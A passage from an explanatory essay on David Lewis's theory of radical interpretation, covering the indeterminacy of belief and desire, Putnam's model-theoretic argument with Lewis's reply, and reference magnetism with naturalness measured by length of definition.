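Both numbers have to be swapped between the worlds, so that the changes in what Karl expects and what he wants compensate for each other. If only the probabilities were swapped, ordering would score −8 and Karl would go without soup.

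Asking someone what they want doesn't help either. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, imagines a diner, Mary, who may want a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. She says she wants an ordinary mushroom soup, but she may think "ordinary mushroom soup" means the kangaroo kind. What she says is part of her behaviour, so it is the same in any two equivalent worlds.

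The exchange also works on a much larger scale. Lewis noted that every decent world is equivalent to some worlds where nature behaves quite unlike anything Karl has observed, and to others where everything he doesn't observe is horribly nasty. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) gives the full proof for a finite number of worlds and describes other ways to distort an interpretation. We could divide a class's probability equally among its worlds and give each one the average V. In the example, worlds 1 and 2 would each have a probability of 0.25 and a V of 8, so Karl would have no view about whether the soup will turn foul and wouldn't care. We could even leave his attitudes undefined for anything finer than a whole class.

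### Preferences Karl can't act on

Theorems in decision theory seem to conflict with this result. They show that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, only one set of credences and utilities could have produced them, apart from the choice of zero and unit for utility. So if we knew all of Karl's preferences, we might expect to work out everything else.

The preferences we would need include some that he can't act on. Before the exchange, he would rather the soup stayed soup than turned foul, and afterwards he prefers the opposite. But he can only choose whether to order, not which of these outcomes occurs. Williams gives the example of a fly on Alpha Centauri, which none of us can cause to keel over. The theorems assume that people have preferences about everything, but their actions reveal only preferences about what they can affect.

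We might try offering Karl a bet on whether the soup turns foul. But somebody would then have to find out and pay him accordingly, so his evidence would differ between the two worlds and they would no longer be equivalent. The bet would help us interpret his attitudes to worlds where people find out about the soup, but not to worlds where nobody ever does.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson believe that Lewis's theory depends on one of these theorems. Elliott replies that Lewis never claimed that preferences alone settle beliefs and desires, and that his appeals to evidence and reasonableness suggest he knew they don't. Elliott also doubts that we can work out someone's preferences by asking what they would choose from a shorter list of options. Suppose Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to keep going and let the other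 cyclist go around him, and his last is to stop. We might expect him to keep going if he couldn't change lanes. But discovering that he can't would give him new evidence, which may lead him to suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and so to prefer stopping.

### The simplifications

Lewis called the simplifications in his proof "dire". He had left out the egocentric character of belief, desire and evidence, the causal side of rational behaviour, the role of intentions, changes in basic values, and people's limited grasp of logic. He proved his result only for this simplified model and conjectured that including these features of real people would make no difference. Some of the omissions do look harmless. For example, we could allow for egocentric beliefs by exchanging the values of possible people at particular times instead of the values of whole worlds.

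Causation matters more. The scores above follow evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good things are likely to be given that the person performs it. After the exchange, Karl's credence that soup is the kind that turns foul is 0.9 if he orders and 0.1 if he doesn't. Ordering has become evidence about soup, though it can't affect what soup is like.

Lewis himself preferred causal decision theory, which disregards evidence of this sort. It has Karl start with his overall credence in each hypothesis about what soup is like, and then ask how good ordering would be if that hypothesis were true. As Williams discovered, this breaks the simple exchange. In his own example, the value of announcing a progressive tax falls from 7.8 to −45. Here is what happens to the soup:

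| | Credence that soup turns foul | Value of ordering | Value of not ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 0.1 | 8 | 2 |
| After exchanging worlds 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| After also exchanging worlds 3 and 4 | 0.9 | 8 | 2 |

In the middle row, Karl should go without soup, but he orders it, so the interpretation no longer fits him. In the last row, swapping the other two worlds as well makes it fit again. Williams proves a general version of this, swapping whole hypotheses about the background causes along with the values of everything Karl might do under each. Lewis's method of swapping individual worlds was therefore wrong by the standards of his own decision theory, but his conclusion survives.

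Another simplifying assumption is that experience makes people certain of things. If Karl sees what looks like soup in a dim room, he may become only 90% confident that it is soup. Williams shows that the exchange still works if experience changes credences without producing certainty. It would fail only if an experience could directly change Karl's credence about what distinguishes the two worlds, such as whether soup turns foul when he isn't observing it.

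### Perception and causal constraints

Karl's mind is connected to real soup, so a constraint based on this connection may seem to rule out the perverse interpretation. Lewis's principles of fit already include some causal constraints, such as the one about round things. In his later work, he added that people constantly gain new, mostly true beliefs about their surroundings. Stalnaker suggests that if contents depend partly on how people's states are caused, this may be enough to prevent widespread indeterminacy.

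I don't think perception alone can do this. Everything that ever reaches Karl's senses is the same in worlds 1 and 2, so he perceives the same things in both. Williams assumes from the start that we know the contents of Karl's evidence and choices, and the exchange still works.

A more generous view of perception pushes the perverse differences further away, but the problem remains. Williams uses "bubble" for the region that includes everything Karl perceives and does. If Karl's evidence consists only of patterns of colour and sound, the bubble is tiny, and the interpretations can disagree about whether there is any soup. If he directly perceives the soup, they must agree about it while he is looking at it. If he directly perceives the stars, the bubble is enormous. But it always has an edge, and fit doesn't determine what he thinks lies beyond it.

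We could go further and require most of Karl's beliefs to be true, including those about things he never observes. Soup doesn't turn foul when people look away, so this requirement would count against the exchanged interpretation. But it would also bring back the crude version of charity, and with it the problem of the stopped clock.

Knowing Karl's actual beliefs would not be enough to settle his desires either. Suppose all his credences are as they were at first, so he is 90% confident that the soup he orders will stay soup, but V is now 0 for world 1 and 80 for world 2. The score of ordering is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 80 = 8, as before. On this interpretation, he has sensible expectations and doesn't care about ordinary soup, but he orders it in the slim hope that it will turn foul. Causal decision theory gives the same answer.

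Stalnaker recommends accepting that what people think depends partly on how they are connected to their environment. He reads Lewis as reluctant to use a causal constraint in this way because Lewis wanted a kind of content that depends only on what happens inside the thinker. Stalnaker also notes that Lewis's own functionalism makes this difficult, since it interprets Karl's states by the role they play in other people.

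### What is left for humanity

Lewis concluded that we need principles of humanity to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. In the soup example the choice is easy, because someone who has had an ordinary life and has always found his soup as he left it has no reason to be 90% confident that it turns foul behind his back. Wanting it to turn foul would be as hard to understand as wanting a saucer of mud. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, also takes the proof to call for a constraint on which attitudes are reasonable.

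Lewis thought that the principle of humanity needed natural properties to rule out perverse interpretations. Schwarz suspects that it could mostly do this without them. If we already know by common sense that people don't believe soup turns into a kangaroo, we may not need to derive this from a general principle about naturalness.

Stalnaker questions how a preference for natural properties could apply to thought at all. When we interpret a language, we can require its words to stand for fairly natural properties, but Karl's dispositions to behave don't contain any words. The best substitute Stalnaker can find is to allow only belief states that some theory could describe in suitably natural terms. He thinks this rule would be too weak, because it seems we could still adjust Karl's beliefs and desires to compensate for each other without breaking it. For instance, the belief that soup turns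 foul when Karl isn't observing it can be stated in a simple sentence made of ordinary words.

Interpreting a language raises a similar problem. McCarthy (2002), in *Radical Interpretation and Indeterminacy*, applies the constraints that Davidson and Lewis proposed to a simple extensional language, in which swapping words that apply to exactly the same things never changes whether a sentence is true. He finds that the constraints allow many incompatible accounts of what the language means, "if any at all". There may be no account that satisfies every constraint, in which case we would have to settle for the best compromise. Much as Lewis did, McCarthy responds by adding a constraint, the Rigidity Condition, which he argues resolves every case in which reference is indeterminate in the way Quine described.

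## Putnam's model-theoretic argument and Lewis's reply to it

In *Models and Reality*, Hilary Putnam (1980) argued that an ideal theory cannot be false, and that it makes no sense to suppose that it could be. An ideal theory is complete and consistent, correctly predicts everything anyone could observe, and is as simple and plausible as we like. Calling it ideal does not assume that it is true. Most people would say that such a theory could still be false, because we might, for instance, all be brains in a vat with a computer supplying our experiences.

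In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis called this conclusion incredible. He compared Putnam to a man who offers a proof that there are no people, himself included. We know in advance that the proof contains a mistake, and we may learn something by finding it.

Lewis found two premises behind the argument, a theory of reference that he named global descriptivism and the fact of elementary logic that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. Like Putnam, he discussed words and left beliefs and desires aside, since he thought that starting with them would only move the problem elsewhere. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, holds that the theory of reference Lewis defended in this reply was never his considered view.

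### From Jack the Ripper to a whole language

Descriptivism is the view that words get their referents from descriptions. In its local form, it explains how we add new words to a language we already understand. When a detective says, "Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other," he is partly guessing that one person did all these things and partly deciding that "Jack the Ripper" will refer to that person. Lewis had used the same method in 1972 for the names "X", "Y" and "Z" in a story about a country-house murder, and for "belief" and "desire".

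Lewis thought local descriptivism was largely right, as long as we don't apply it too strictly. If nobody did everything on the detective's list, the name can refer to whoever came closest. If two people came equally close, it refers indeterminately to both. Lewis accepted this moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations still have a lot in common. Several new names can also be introduced together, as X, Y and Z were.

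This method depends on older words that already have referents. To explain how those words got their referents, we might apply the method to larger and larger families of words, until it covers the whole language. The speakers' total theory then takes the place of the detective's hypothesis. According to this view, called global descriptivism, the correct interpretation of the speakers' language is whichever one makes their total theory true, or as nearly true as possible.

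Global descriptivism, which tries to fix the meanings of all words at once, fails because local descriptivism relied on older words whose meanings were already fixed. The description "did this, that and the other" picked out one man only because it already stood for certain deeds. If we can choose what every word stands for, we can nearly always make the theory true.

### Moving every referent at once

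Suppose a world contains only a cat, an oak and a pebble. The oak is heavier than the cat, and the cat is heavier than the pebble. Our language for this world has one name, "Nana", one predicate, "is a cat", and one relation, "is heavier than", along with logical words such as "not", "and" and "everything".

Now replace the cat with the oak, the oak with the pebble, and the pebble with the cat, and make the same replacements in whatever each word stood for:

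| | Ordinary interpretation | Rotated interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" refers to | the cat | the oak |
| "is a cat" applies to | the cat | the oak |
| "is heavier than" relates | the oak to the cat, the oak to the pebble, the cat to the pebble | the pebble to the oak, the pebble to the cat, the oak to the cat |

Every sentence keeps its truth value, even though no word stands for what it did before. "Nana is a cat" is still true, because "Nana" now refers to the oak and "is a cat" applies to it. "Something is heavier than Nana" was true because of the oak and is now true because of the pebble. "Nana is heavier than everything else" is still false, because the oak doesn't bear the new relation to the pebble.

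To see why this always works, write π for the replacement, so that π(cat) is the oak. If a name used to refer to a, it now refers to π(a). If a predicate used to apply to the members of a class F, it now applies to the members of π(F), the class we get by replacing each member of F. Since π never replaces two different things with the same thing,

π(a) is in π(F) if and only if a is in F.

The same is true of pairs and relations, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep theirs too, because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences with "everything" and "something" also keep theirs, because π only rearranges the three things and doesn't add or remove any.

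There are six ways to arrange three things, so this language has at least six interpretations that agree about every sentence. Putnam's own example swaps cats with dogs and adjusts all the other predicates to match. In the version in PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, "cat" might apply to cherries. Davidson had reinterpreted "Rome is a city in Italy" in a similar way, and in 1974 Lewis had seen no way to rule that out.

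### Making a false theory true

A permutation like this can't turn a mistake into a truth, because false sentences stay false. To do that, we have to choose the referents with particular sentences in mind. Suppose the speakers' total theory is that Nana is a cat and that Nana is heavier than everything else. On the ordinary interpretation, they are wrong about her weight. On each of these two interpretations, their whole theory is true:

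| | Tree interpretation | List interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" refers to | the oak | the cat |
| "is a cat" applies to | the oak | the cat |
| "is heavier than" relates | heavier things to lighter things, as usual | the cat to the oak, the cat to the pebble, the oak to the pebble |

On the tree interpretation, the speakers are talking about an oak, and they are right that it is the heaviest thing. On the list interpretation, they are talking about the cat, but "is heavier than" stands for a relation we specified by listing pairs. Any class of pairs counts as a relation, just as any class of things counts as a property.

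According to global descriptivism, an interpretation is correct if it makes the total theory true, so the speakers have made no mistake. They would also have been right if they had believed that nothing is heavier than anything, because we could have interpreted "heavier than" as a relation that never holds.

No interpretation can make a contradiction true, or make "there are at least four things" true of a world with three. Lewis wrote "almost" twice because the world must have enough things in it and the theory must be consistent.

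Putnam presented his argument with some famous theorems from model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make which sentences true. Lewis pointed out that it needs hardly any of this:

1. A consistent theory is true in some model, which consists of a collection of objects and an assignment of referents to the theory's words.
2. If the world has enough things in it, we can pair each object in the model with a different thing in the world.
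3. We let each word stand for the things paired with whatever it stood for in the model.
4. The theory is now true of the world, for the same reason that the rotated interpretation preserved every truth value.

Theorems from model theory refine the argument. One of them, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, implies that if an ordinary formal theory has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size, so any infinite world is big enough for it. Lewis didn't think this refinement mattered much, because it would be incredible enough if an ideal theory could be wrong only about how many things there are.

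Putnam also takes account of observation in *Models and Reality*. He requires the ideal theory to agree with every true report about observable things, and he considers only interpretations on which words like "red" and "touches" apply correctly to those things. Many interpretations remain, because such words also apply to things too small to see, and no such requirement applies to words for unobservable things. Similarly, the interpretations of Karl's attitudes to soup agreed about everything he observed but disagreed about the rest. If people directly observe only their own sensations, then on Putnam's argument even "cat" and "dog" have no settled referents.

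### Newman's version of 1928

Lewis noted that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had anticipated the argument almost half a century earlier, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell. Russell had claimed that all we can know about the world beyond our perceptions is its structure.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained structure with a map of a group of people. The map has a dot for each person and a line between two dots whenever those two people know each other. Being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone, but the dots have the same structure as the group because the lines match who knows whom.

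Newman objected that if we know only that *some* relation gives the unperceived world a certain structure, we know nothing about that world except how many things it contains. If we draw the structure as a map of dots joined by lines, we can give any collection of the right size that structure by pairing each member with its own dot and counting two members as related whenever a line joins their dots.

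### Just more theory

Lewis considered three responses to Putnam. Either global descriptivism is false, or Putnam's conclusion is true, or the assumptions behind the whole discussion are flawed. He firmly rejected the last two and concluded that something more than the truth of our total theory must constrain what our words refer to.

Lewis also noticed that the argument never uses the assumption that the theory is ideal. If global descriptivism is true, so is any consistent total theory, however badly it predicts our observations. Lewis guessed that Putnam might have meant a different version of global descriptivism, on which our words refer to whatever would make true the theory we would reach by improving our present one forever. *A Note on Global Descriptivism and Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument* argues that Lewis conceded too much, because global descriptivism, on its only reasonable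 reading, doesn't imply that an ideal theory must be true.

Causation is an obvious candidate for the missing constraint. On this view, "Nana" refers to the cat because the cat, and not the oak, causes people to say "Nana". Putnam replied that adding a causal theory of reference to our total theory is "just adding more theory", because we can reinterpret the added sentences like any others.

Suppose the speakers add "Nana causes us to say 'Nana'" to their theory. We can extend the rotated interpretation to this sentence by leaving their utterances unrotated and letting "causes" stand for a new relation, which the oak bears to the utterances that the cat really causes. The added sentence is then true, and "Nana" still refers to the oak. According to Putnam, a causal definition of reference can't settle what "Nana" refers to unless something has already attached the word "causes" to one definite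 relation.

Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood the constraint. It requires that the referent of "Nana" cause us to say "Nana", not that the sentence "Nana causes us to say 'Nana'" come out true under the interpretation. The oak doesn't cause those utterances, whatever anyone means by "causes", so the rotated interpretation breaks the constraint. Lewis therefore distinguished conforming to the constraint from satisfying a theory of it.

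### Does the distinction beg the question?

Putnam might object that Lewis takes the reference of "cause" for granted. If we don't yet know how any word can refer to one thing rather than another, we don't know how the words Lewis uses to state the constraint can either.

Lewis described this objection as a game between a Challenger and a Respondent. The Challenger asks how determinate reference is possible, and the Respondent answers by describing a constraint on reference. The Challenger then asks how the words in that description got their reference. If the Respondent repeats his answer, he begs the question, and if he gives a new one, the Challenger asks again. The Respondent can't win the game, but his answer may still be correct, and his words may have determinate reference because of the constraint he used them to describe.

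Lewis took more seriously another reason for the "just more theory" reply, which is that words refer as they do because we have decided that they should. As Putnam put it, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." On this view, a constraint applies only because we stipulate it, and what we stipulate becomes part of our total theory. Lewis rejected this view, and took the main lesson of the paradox to be that what we say and think doesn't settle what our words refer to, or even how that gets settled.

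Lewis also found it odd that Putnam exempted from his argument people who believe that the mind grasps things by supernatural means. Lewis asked why we should be better able to refer to a cat by getting her "into the grasp of our noetic rays" than by holding her in our hands. The word "grasps" is open to reinterpretation if "causes" is.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, which has the same title as Lewis's paper, Bas van Fraassen (1997) tried to escape Putnam's conclusion without adding a constraint on interpretation. He thinks the argument fails at its last step, where Putnam moves from "some interpretation makes the theory true" to "the theory is true". When we talk about our own language, an interpretation on which "cat" applies to dogs is wrong. If every interpretation that makes our theory true gets some word wrong in this way, the theory is false.

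His example is a language whose only non-logical word is "water", and the theory that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many things aren't. If "water" refers to water and the world contains only finitely many water molecules, the theory is false. To avoid this result, Putnam has to insist that nothing fixes what "water" refers to.

Van Fraassen thinks we can't coherently worry about what the words of our own language refer to. English could have developed differently, so that "cat" referred to bats, but nobody who uses "cat" as a word of their own language can deny that it refers to cats. He calls sentences like "'cat' refers to cats" pragmatic tautologies. A Dutch speaker learning English can ask in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for cats, and needs evidence to find out. When we ask the same question in English, there is nothing to find out. Van Fraassen concludes that the question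 of how reference is fixed is a pseudo-problem.

In response, Frisch distinguishes two questions in *Van Fraassen's Dissolution of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument* (1999). One is what "cat" refers to, and Putnam agrees that we know the answer. The other is what *makes* "cat" refer to cats, and someone can be certain that it does without knowing why. To dismiss this second question, van Fraassen would need a theory of reference on which it does not arise. Frisch finds one in Putnam's own work. Putnam holds that "'cat' refers to cats" follows from the definition of "refers", and that the meaning of a word depends on how we use it.

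Frisch's second question is the one Lewis asked about Karl. We want to know which facts about Karl make "ownsnay" refer to snow, and being told that "snow" refers to snow doesn't help. Van Fraassen himself says that his solution works only for our own language and wouldn't help anthropologists studying recordings of an unfamiliar one. Karl's language isn't ours, so the solution doesn't help us interpret him either.

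Lewis's distinction seems right. Whether the oak causes anyone to say "Nana" doesn't depend on what the word "causes" means, so we can't make the oak meet a causal constraint by reinterpreting that word. But the distinction only shows that a further constraint could help, not that there is one. Lewis believed there was one because he thought Putnam's conclusion was obviously false, which won't persuade anyone willing to accept that conclusion.

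### Why Lewis declined a causal constraint

Many philosophers would have been satisfied to say that causation fixes reference. Lewis thought that causal theories of reference often give the right answer but sometimes do worse than old-fashioned descriptions, and that in some puzzling cases the two seem to conflict. Putnam mentions that if a word refers to the main source of the beliefs we express with it, then "electron" would refer to textbooks if, as may well be the case, they are the main source of our beliefs about electrons.

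Lewis preferred to include causes in the descriptions, a view he called causal descriptivism. Someone who knows very little about trees might think of beeches as "the trees that are, in a certain way, the source of my uses of the word 'beech'". The word then refers to whatever fits that description, as in the detective's method. Lewis thought that causal descriptivism works whenever a causal theory does, and that we can easily combine causal descriptions with others where a causal theory fails.

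Causal descriptivism has a disadvantage, since Putnam's reply does apply to it. The speaker believes the causal description, so it is part of the total theory and we can reinterpret it along with everything else. Lewis admitted that it is just more theory, and he advised defenders of a genuine causal constraint not to exchange it for causal descriptivism. He had chosen causal descriptivism himself, so he needed a different constraint to answer Putnam.

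### Merrill's suggestion

Lewis answered Putnam with a constraint on reference that he took from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists in 1980 without being one himself. According to Lewis, this constraint depends on the referents themselves and not on what speakers think or how they are causally connected to the world. Only elite classes, which Lewis called natural properties, are eligible to be referents. Lewis had discussed the proposal in *New Work* in 1983, a year before his reply to Putnam.

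In the three-object world, Merrill's constraint rules out the list interpretation because the pairs on the list have nothing in common except that we listed them. Being heavier, by contrast, depends on mass, which Lewis gives as a likely example of a fundamental property.

The tree interpretation is harder to rule out, because oaks are as eligible to be referents as cats are, and resemble one another about as much. Eligibility counts against this interpretation only if the speakers have further beliefs. If they also believe that cats purr, chase mice and have kittens, then keeping all their beliefs true of oaks would require increasingly strange referents for "purr", "mice" and "kittens". Lewis's reply to Putnam needs only the modest result that, once ineligible referents are excluded, there is no longer a guarantee that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, so even an ideal theory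 might be false.

Lewis expected Putnam to say that a theory of eligibility is just more theory too, since we can reinterpret "eligible" to apply to whatever we like. He answered as he had for causation, that the referents must actually be eligible, and it isn't enough for a sentence that calls them "eligible" to come out true. Lewis added that our theories can't be what creates the joints in nature, or Putnam's argument would apply again.

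Newman had considered a similar way out for Russell in 1928 and rejected it. Russell could have tried to exclude "fictitious" relations, whose only property is that they hold between certain things, but Newman thought this would exclude too little. Suppose we name four objects a, α, β and γ, and want a relation that holds between a and each of the others but between no other pairs. We can use the relation of having names from different alphabets, which is trivial but not fictitious. Russell would therefore have to exclude trivial relations as well and admit only *important* ones. But he had said that we know nothing about the relevant relations except which things they hold between, so importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman thought was absurd.

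Lewis was willing to accept something quite like it. Putnam told a conference in 1982 that Lewis's elite classes sounded "spooky" and "medieval", and he claimed that they conflict with physicalism. Lewis replied that physicalists, of all people, should accept them, because physicists claim to discover which properties are elite. Van Fraassen objects that nobody has to accept this metaphysics unless they already think the reference of a whole language needs explaining. *A Note on Realism* argues that Merrill's defence of realism is inadequate.

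Merrill had treated eligibility as all or nothing. Lewis preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, because some words, such as "grue", have referents that are not very eligible.

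## How naturalness makes some contents more eligible than others

When eligibility comes in degrees, each complete interpretation of a language gets one score for how natural its referents are and another for how well it fits what the speakers say. The correct interpretation has the best combination of the two. David Lewis arrived at this version through a simpler one, in which a property is either eligible or not.

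### Why eligibility comes in degrees

Suppose that the logical words already have their usual meanings and that all the other words are predicates. In the simple version, the things a predicate applies to must be exactly those that share some natural property. An interpretation is correct if it obeys this rule for every predicate and makes the speakers' theory true. If there are few natural properties, there may be only one such interpretation, or none.

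It is difficult to draw the line between natural and unnatural properties because the sharp lines available are, as Lewis put it, "not in the right places." If only the perfectly natural properties are eligible, "cat" and almost every other ordinary word have no eligible referent. If every property we can define from them in finitely many steps is eligible, far too many gruesome properties are eligible.

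Lewis graded classes by naturalness instead of sorting them into two groups. He ranked the silver things above the metal things, the metal things above the green things, and the green things above the grue things. Even the grue things rank far above most classes, whose members are utterly miscellaneous.

Particular objects also differ in eligibility. Lewis compared a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous, ever-changing matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly at Bruce's boundary but not at the chunk's. Bruce also plays a much larger causal role. The cat is therefore a much more eligible referent for "Bruce" than the chunk is, even though both exist.

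### Measuring naturalness by length of definition

Lewis needed a way to compare properties that aren't perfectly natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* points out that he said very little about this, but he did suggest that less natural properties are connected to the perfectly natural ones by "chains of definability". The longer the chain, the less natural the property. Whether this proposal succeeds is an open question, according to the entry.

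Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, spells out how definitions determine a property's degree of naturalness. The definitions are all in one base language, which has a predicate for each perfectly natural property and a small stock of logical expressions, such as "and", "not", "everything" and "is identical to". A formula φ(x) of this language defines a property if, necessarily, a thing has the property exactly when φ is true of it. A property may have many definitions, and its degree of naturalness is the length of the shortest, so a lower number means a more natural property. One simple way to measure length is to count connectives.

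Here is the count for an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It assumes that being charged (C) and being adjacent (A) are perfectly natural.

| Property | Definition | Connectives |
|---|---|---|
| Being charged | Cx | 0 |
| Being adjacent to something charged | ∃y(Axy ∧ Cy) | 1 |
| Being adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged | ∃y(Axy ∧ ¬Cy ∧ ∃z(Ayz ∧ Cz)) | 4 |

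### Counting green and grue

To keep the count for grue short, let's pretend that green (G), blue (B) and "observed before *t*" (O) are all primitive predicates of the base language. Then the shortest definition of grue that uses only "and", "or" and "not" is

grue = (G ∧ O) ∨ (B ∧ ¬O).

This has four connectives, and green has none, so green is more natural.

But suppose we had started with different primitives. Call a thing *bleen* if it is blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. If grue (R) and bleen (L) are primitive, then the definition of green is

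green = (R ∧ O) ∨ (L ∧ ¬O).

This is correct, because a thing observed before *t* is green just in case it is grue, and any other thing is green just in case it is bleen. The counts are now reversed:

| Primitives | Green | Blue | Grue | Bleen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, blue, "observed before *t*" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Grue, bleen, "observed before *t*" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Counting connectives therefore can't show by itself that green is more natural than grue. The result depends on the choice of base language, and if that choice were up to us, naturalness would be too. Lewis needed one base language to be objectively privileged, and he thought one was, because some properties are perfectly natural whatever words anyone uses.

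Green and blue are not among those properties, so their real definitions must be long. Suppose the shortest definitions of G, B and O in the real base language have g, b and o connectives. Substituting them into the definition of grue gives a total of g + b + 2o + 4, which is more than g. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to accept the same total, because the count doesn't use their words or ours. Grue might have a shorter definition that doesn't use green and blue, but there is no obvious reason to expect one.

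Lewis had the same problem with laws of nature. He thought the laws are the generalizations in whichever true theory best combines simplicity with strength. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, explains how an artificial predicate would ruin this account. For any long and complicated theory, we can define P as the property that everything has if the theory is true and nothing has otherwise. The single axiom "something is P" then rules out exactly the same possibilities as the whole theory, and hardly any axiom could be shorter. Lewis prevented this by requiring us to state every theory in terms of perfectly natural properties before judging its simplicity.

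An artificial connective would cause as much trouble as an artificial predicate. If the base language had a connective meaning "if …, then …, otherwise …", we could define grue with only one connective, as "if observed before *t*, then green, otherwise blue". Williams suggests that Lewis could also treat some logical operations as elite, perhaps including conjunction and negation, but not a complex operation on twenty-five sentences.

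### Scoring a whole interpretation

An interpretation assigns referents to all the words of a language, so we need a score for the whole vocabulary. Williams proposes adding up the definition lengths of all the referents. The interpretation with the lowest total is the most eligible. In the pretend base language with green and blue as primitives, interpreting "green" and "blue" as green and blue adds nothing to the total, while interpreting them as grue and bleen adds eight.

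Eligibility counts against Putnam's permutations because permuted referents usually take longer to define. On a permuted interpretation, "is a cat" applies to whatever replaces a cat. To define that class, we would normally define cats and then describe the replacement. Williams points out that if the definition of cats has n symbols, the new one has at least n + 1. The definitions of the other predicates grow in a similar way, so the permuted interpretation has a greater total definition length, unless some of its referents happen to have short definitions of their own.

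It matters that definition lengths are numbers and not just rankings. Williams imagines a language with only three predicates and three interpretations of it, A, B and C, whose referents rank as follows:

| Predicate | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A | B | C |
| "tree" | B | C | A |
| "human" | C | A | B |

Suppose interpretations A, B and C each assign referents to the same three words, and we rank the referents of each word by naturalness. If A beats B on two of the words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, the rankings don't tell us which interpretation is best. Comparing the lengths of the referents' definitions in perfectly natural terms can settle it. If A's referent for "tree" takes 30 connectives to define and all the other referents take between 10 and 12, A is clearly the worst. Anyone who treats "more natural than" as basic, without defining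 it by length, needs another way to get from comparisons of single properties to comparisons of whole interpretations.

Williams argues that eligibility follows from something Lewis already believed, and isn't a special rule brought in to block Putnam's argument. In 1975 Lewis held that the words of a language mean whatever the best grammar for it implies, but he worried that such meanings were "no more objective than our notion of a best grammar". Part of what makes a grammar good is simplicity. A grammar written in the base language has an entry for each word, and a referent with a long definition needs a long entry. We can therefore measure a grammar's simplicity by adding up the lengths of its definitions, which doesn't depend on what anyone finds simple. This is a reconstruction, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis never explicitly revised his 1975 account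 in this way.

### Trading eligibility against fit

Lewis said that the correct interpretations of our language were the ones that did best "on balance", counting fit as well as eligibility. If eligibility were all that mattered, every predicate would stand for a perfectly natural property, such as quark colour (a property of quarks unrelated to the colours we see). But people had words for cats, sticks and stars long before they had a word for quark colour.

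Consider three possible referents for "cat" in the mouths of people who know nothing of physics:

| Referent | Definition | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Things with a certain quark colour | Very short | Terrible, because nearly everything people say about cats would be false |
| Cats | Long | Good |
| Cats that somebody observes, and dogs that nobody ever observes | Longer | Nearly as good, because what people say about the animals they meet would still be true |

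The word "cat" does not mean quark colour, because that meaning does not fit how people use the word, and it does not mean a mixture of cats and dogs, because that mixture is too unnatural to be an eligible meaning. No word meant quark colour until people began to say things that fitted it better than any other property.

Fit can also favour a less natural referent. Green is a more eligible referent for "grue" than grue is. But philosophers introduced "grue" with an explicit definition, and they say that a blue thing nobody observes before *t* is grue. Interpreting the word to mean green would make the definition and many other remarks false, for only a small gain in naturalness.

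Lewis did not specify how to weigh the two scores against each other. He said the trade-off is vague and accepted that this leaves some reference moderately indeterminate, though he was unsure how much. In a footnote, he granted that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. So his constraint may do little to settle what Quine's "gavagai" refers to, even if it rules out Putnam's stranger interpretations.

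Philosophers call the resulting view reference magnetism, because natural properties seem to attract words. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, distinguishes the claim that naturalness only breaks ties between referents that fit equally well from the claim that it can also override a difference in fit. Lewis balances naturalness against fit, which allows both. Suppose that people have always called some pieces of fool's gold "gold". Their usage might fit the class of things that are either gold or fool's gold slightly better than it fits the element. But the element is much more natural, so "gold" can refer to it, and the people were sometimes wrong. Chalmers agrees that "gold" refers to the element but suspects that speakers' own judgments about such cases explain why.

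### Newtonian mass

The word "mass", as physicists used it before relativity, is a case in which usage seems evenly split. Followers of Newton believed that a body's mass is the same for every observer, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. According to relativity, no quantity satisfies both beliefs. Rest mass, m, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass also includes a contribution from the body's kinetic energy, and at speed v it equals

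m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Momentum is relativistic mass times velocity, but relativistic mass depends on how fast the observer is moving. For a body travelling as fast as the Earth orbits the Sun, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, so nothing Newtonian physicists did with everyday objects could have distinguished them.

The philosopher Hartry Field concluded in 1973 that there is no fact about which of the two the Newtonians meant. He held that their word "partially refers" to both, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Lewis cited the example with approval, as a case of moderate indeterminacy. He hadn't yet introduced eligibility, and he didn't return to the example once he had.

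Williams thinks that naturalness settles whether Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. If rest mass is perfectly natural, we can define relativistic mass only by adding something to it, so rest mass is more eligible. Newton was then talking about rest mass, which is also what physicists today usually mean by "mass". An attraction of this view is that we can say Newton had some false beliefs about mass, rather than that he had no definite subject.

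The example is weaker evidence for Lewis's theory than it may seem. Williams himself notes that a causal theory of reference could give the same answer, if rest mass is what enters into causal relations. The answer also depends on which quantities are fundamental. If energy (E) and momentum (p) were fundamental and rest mass were not, we would have to define rest mass as √(E² − p²c²) / c² and relativistic mass as E / c². Relativistic mass would then have the shorter definition, much as grue does when grue and bleen are primitive.

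### Eligible beliefs and desires
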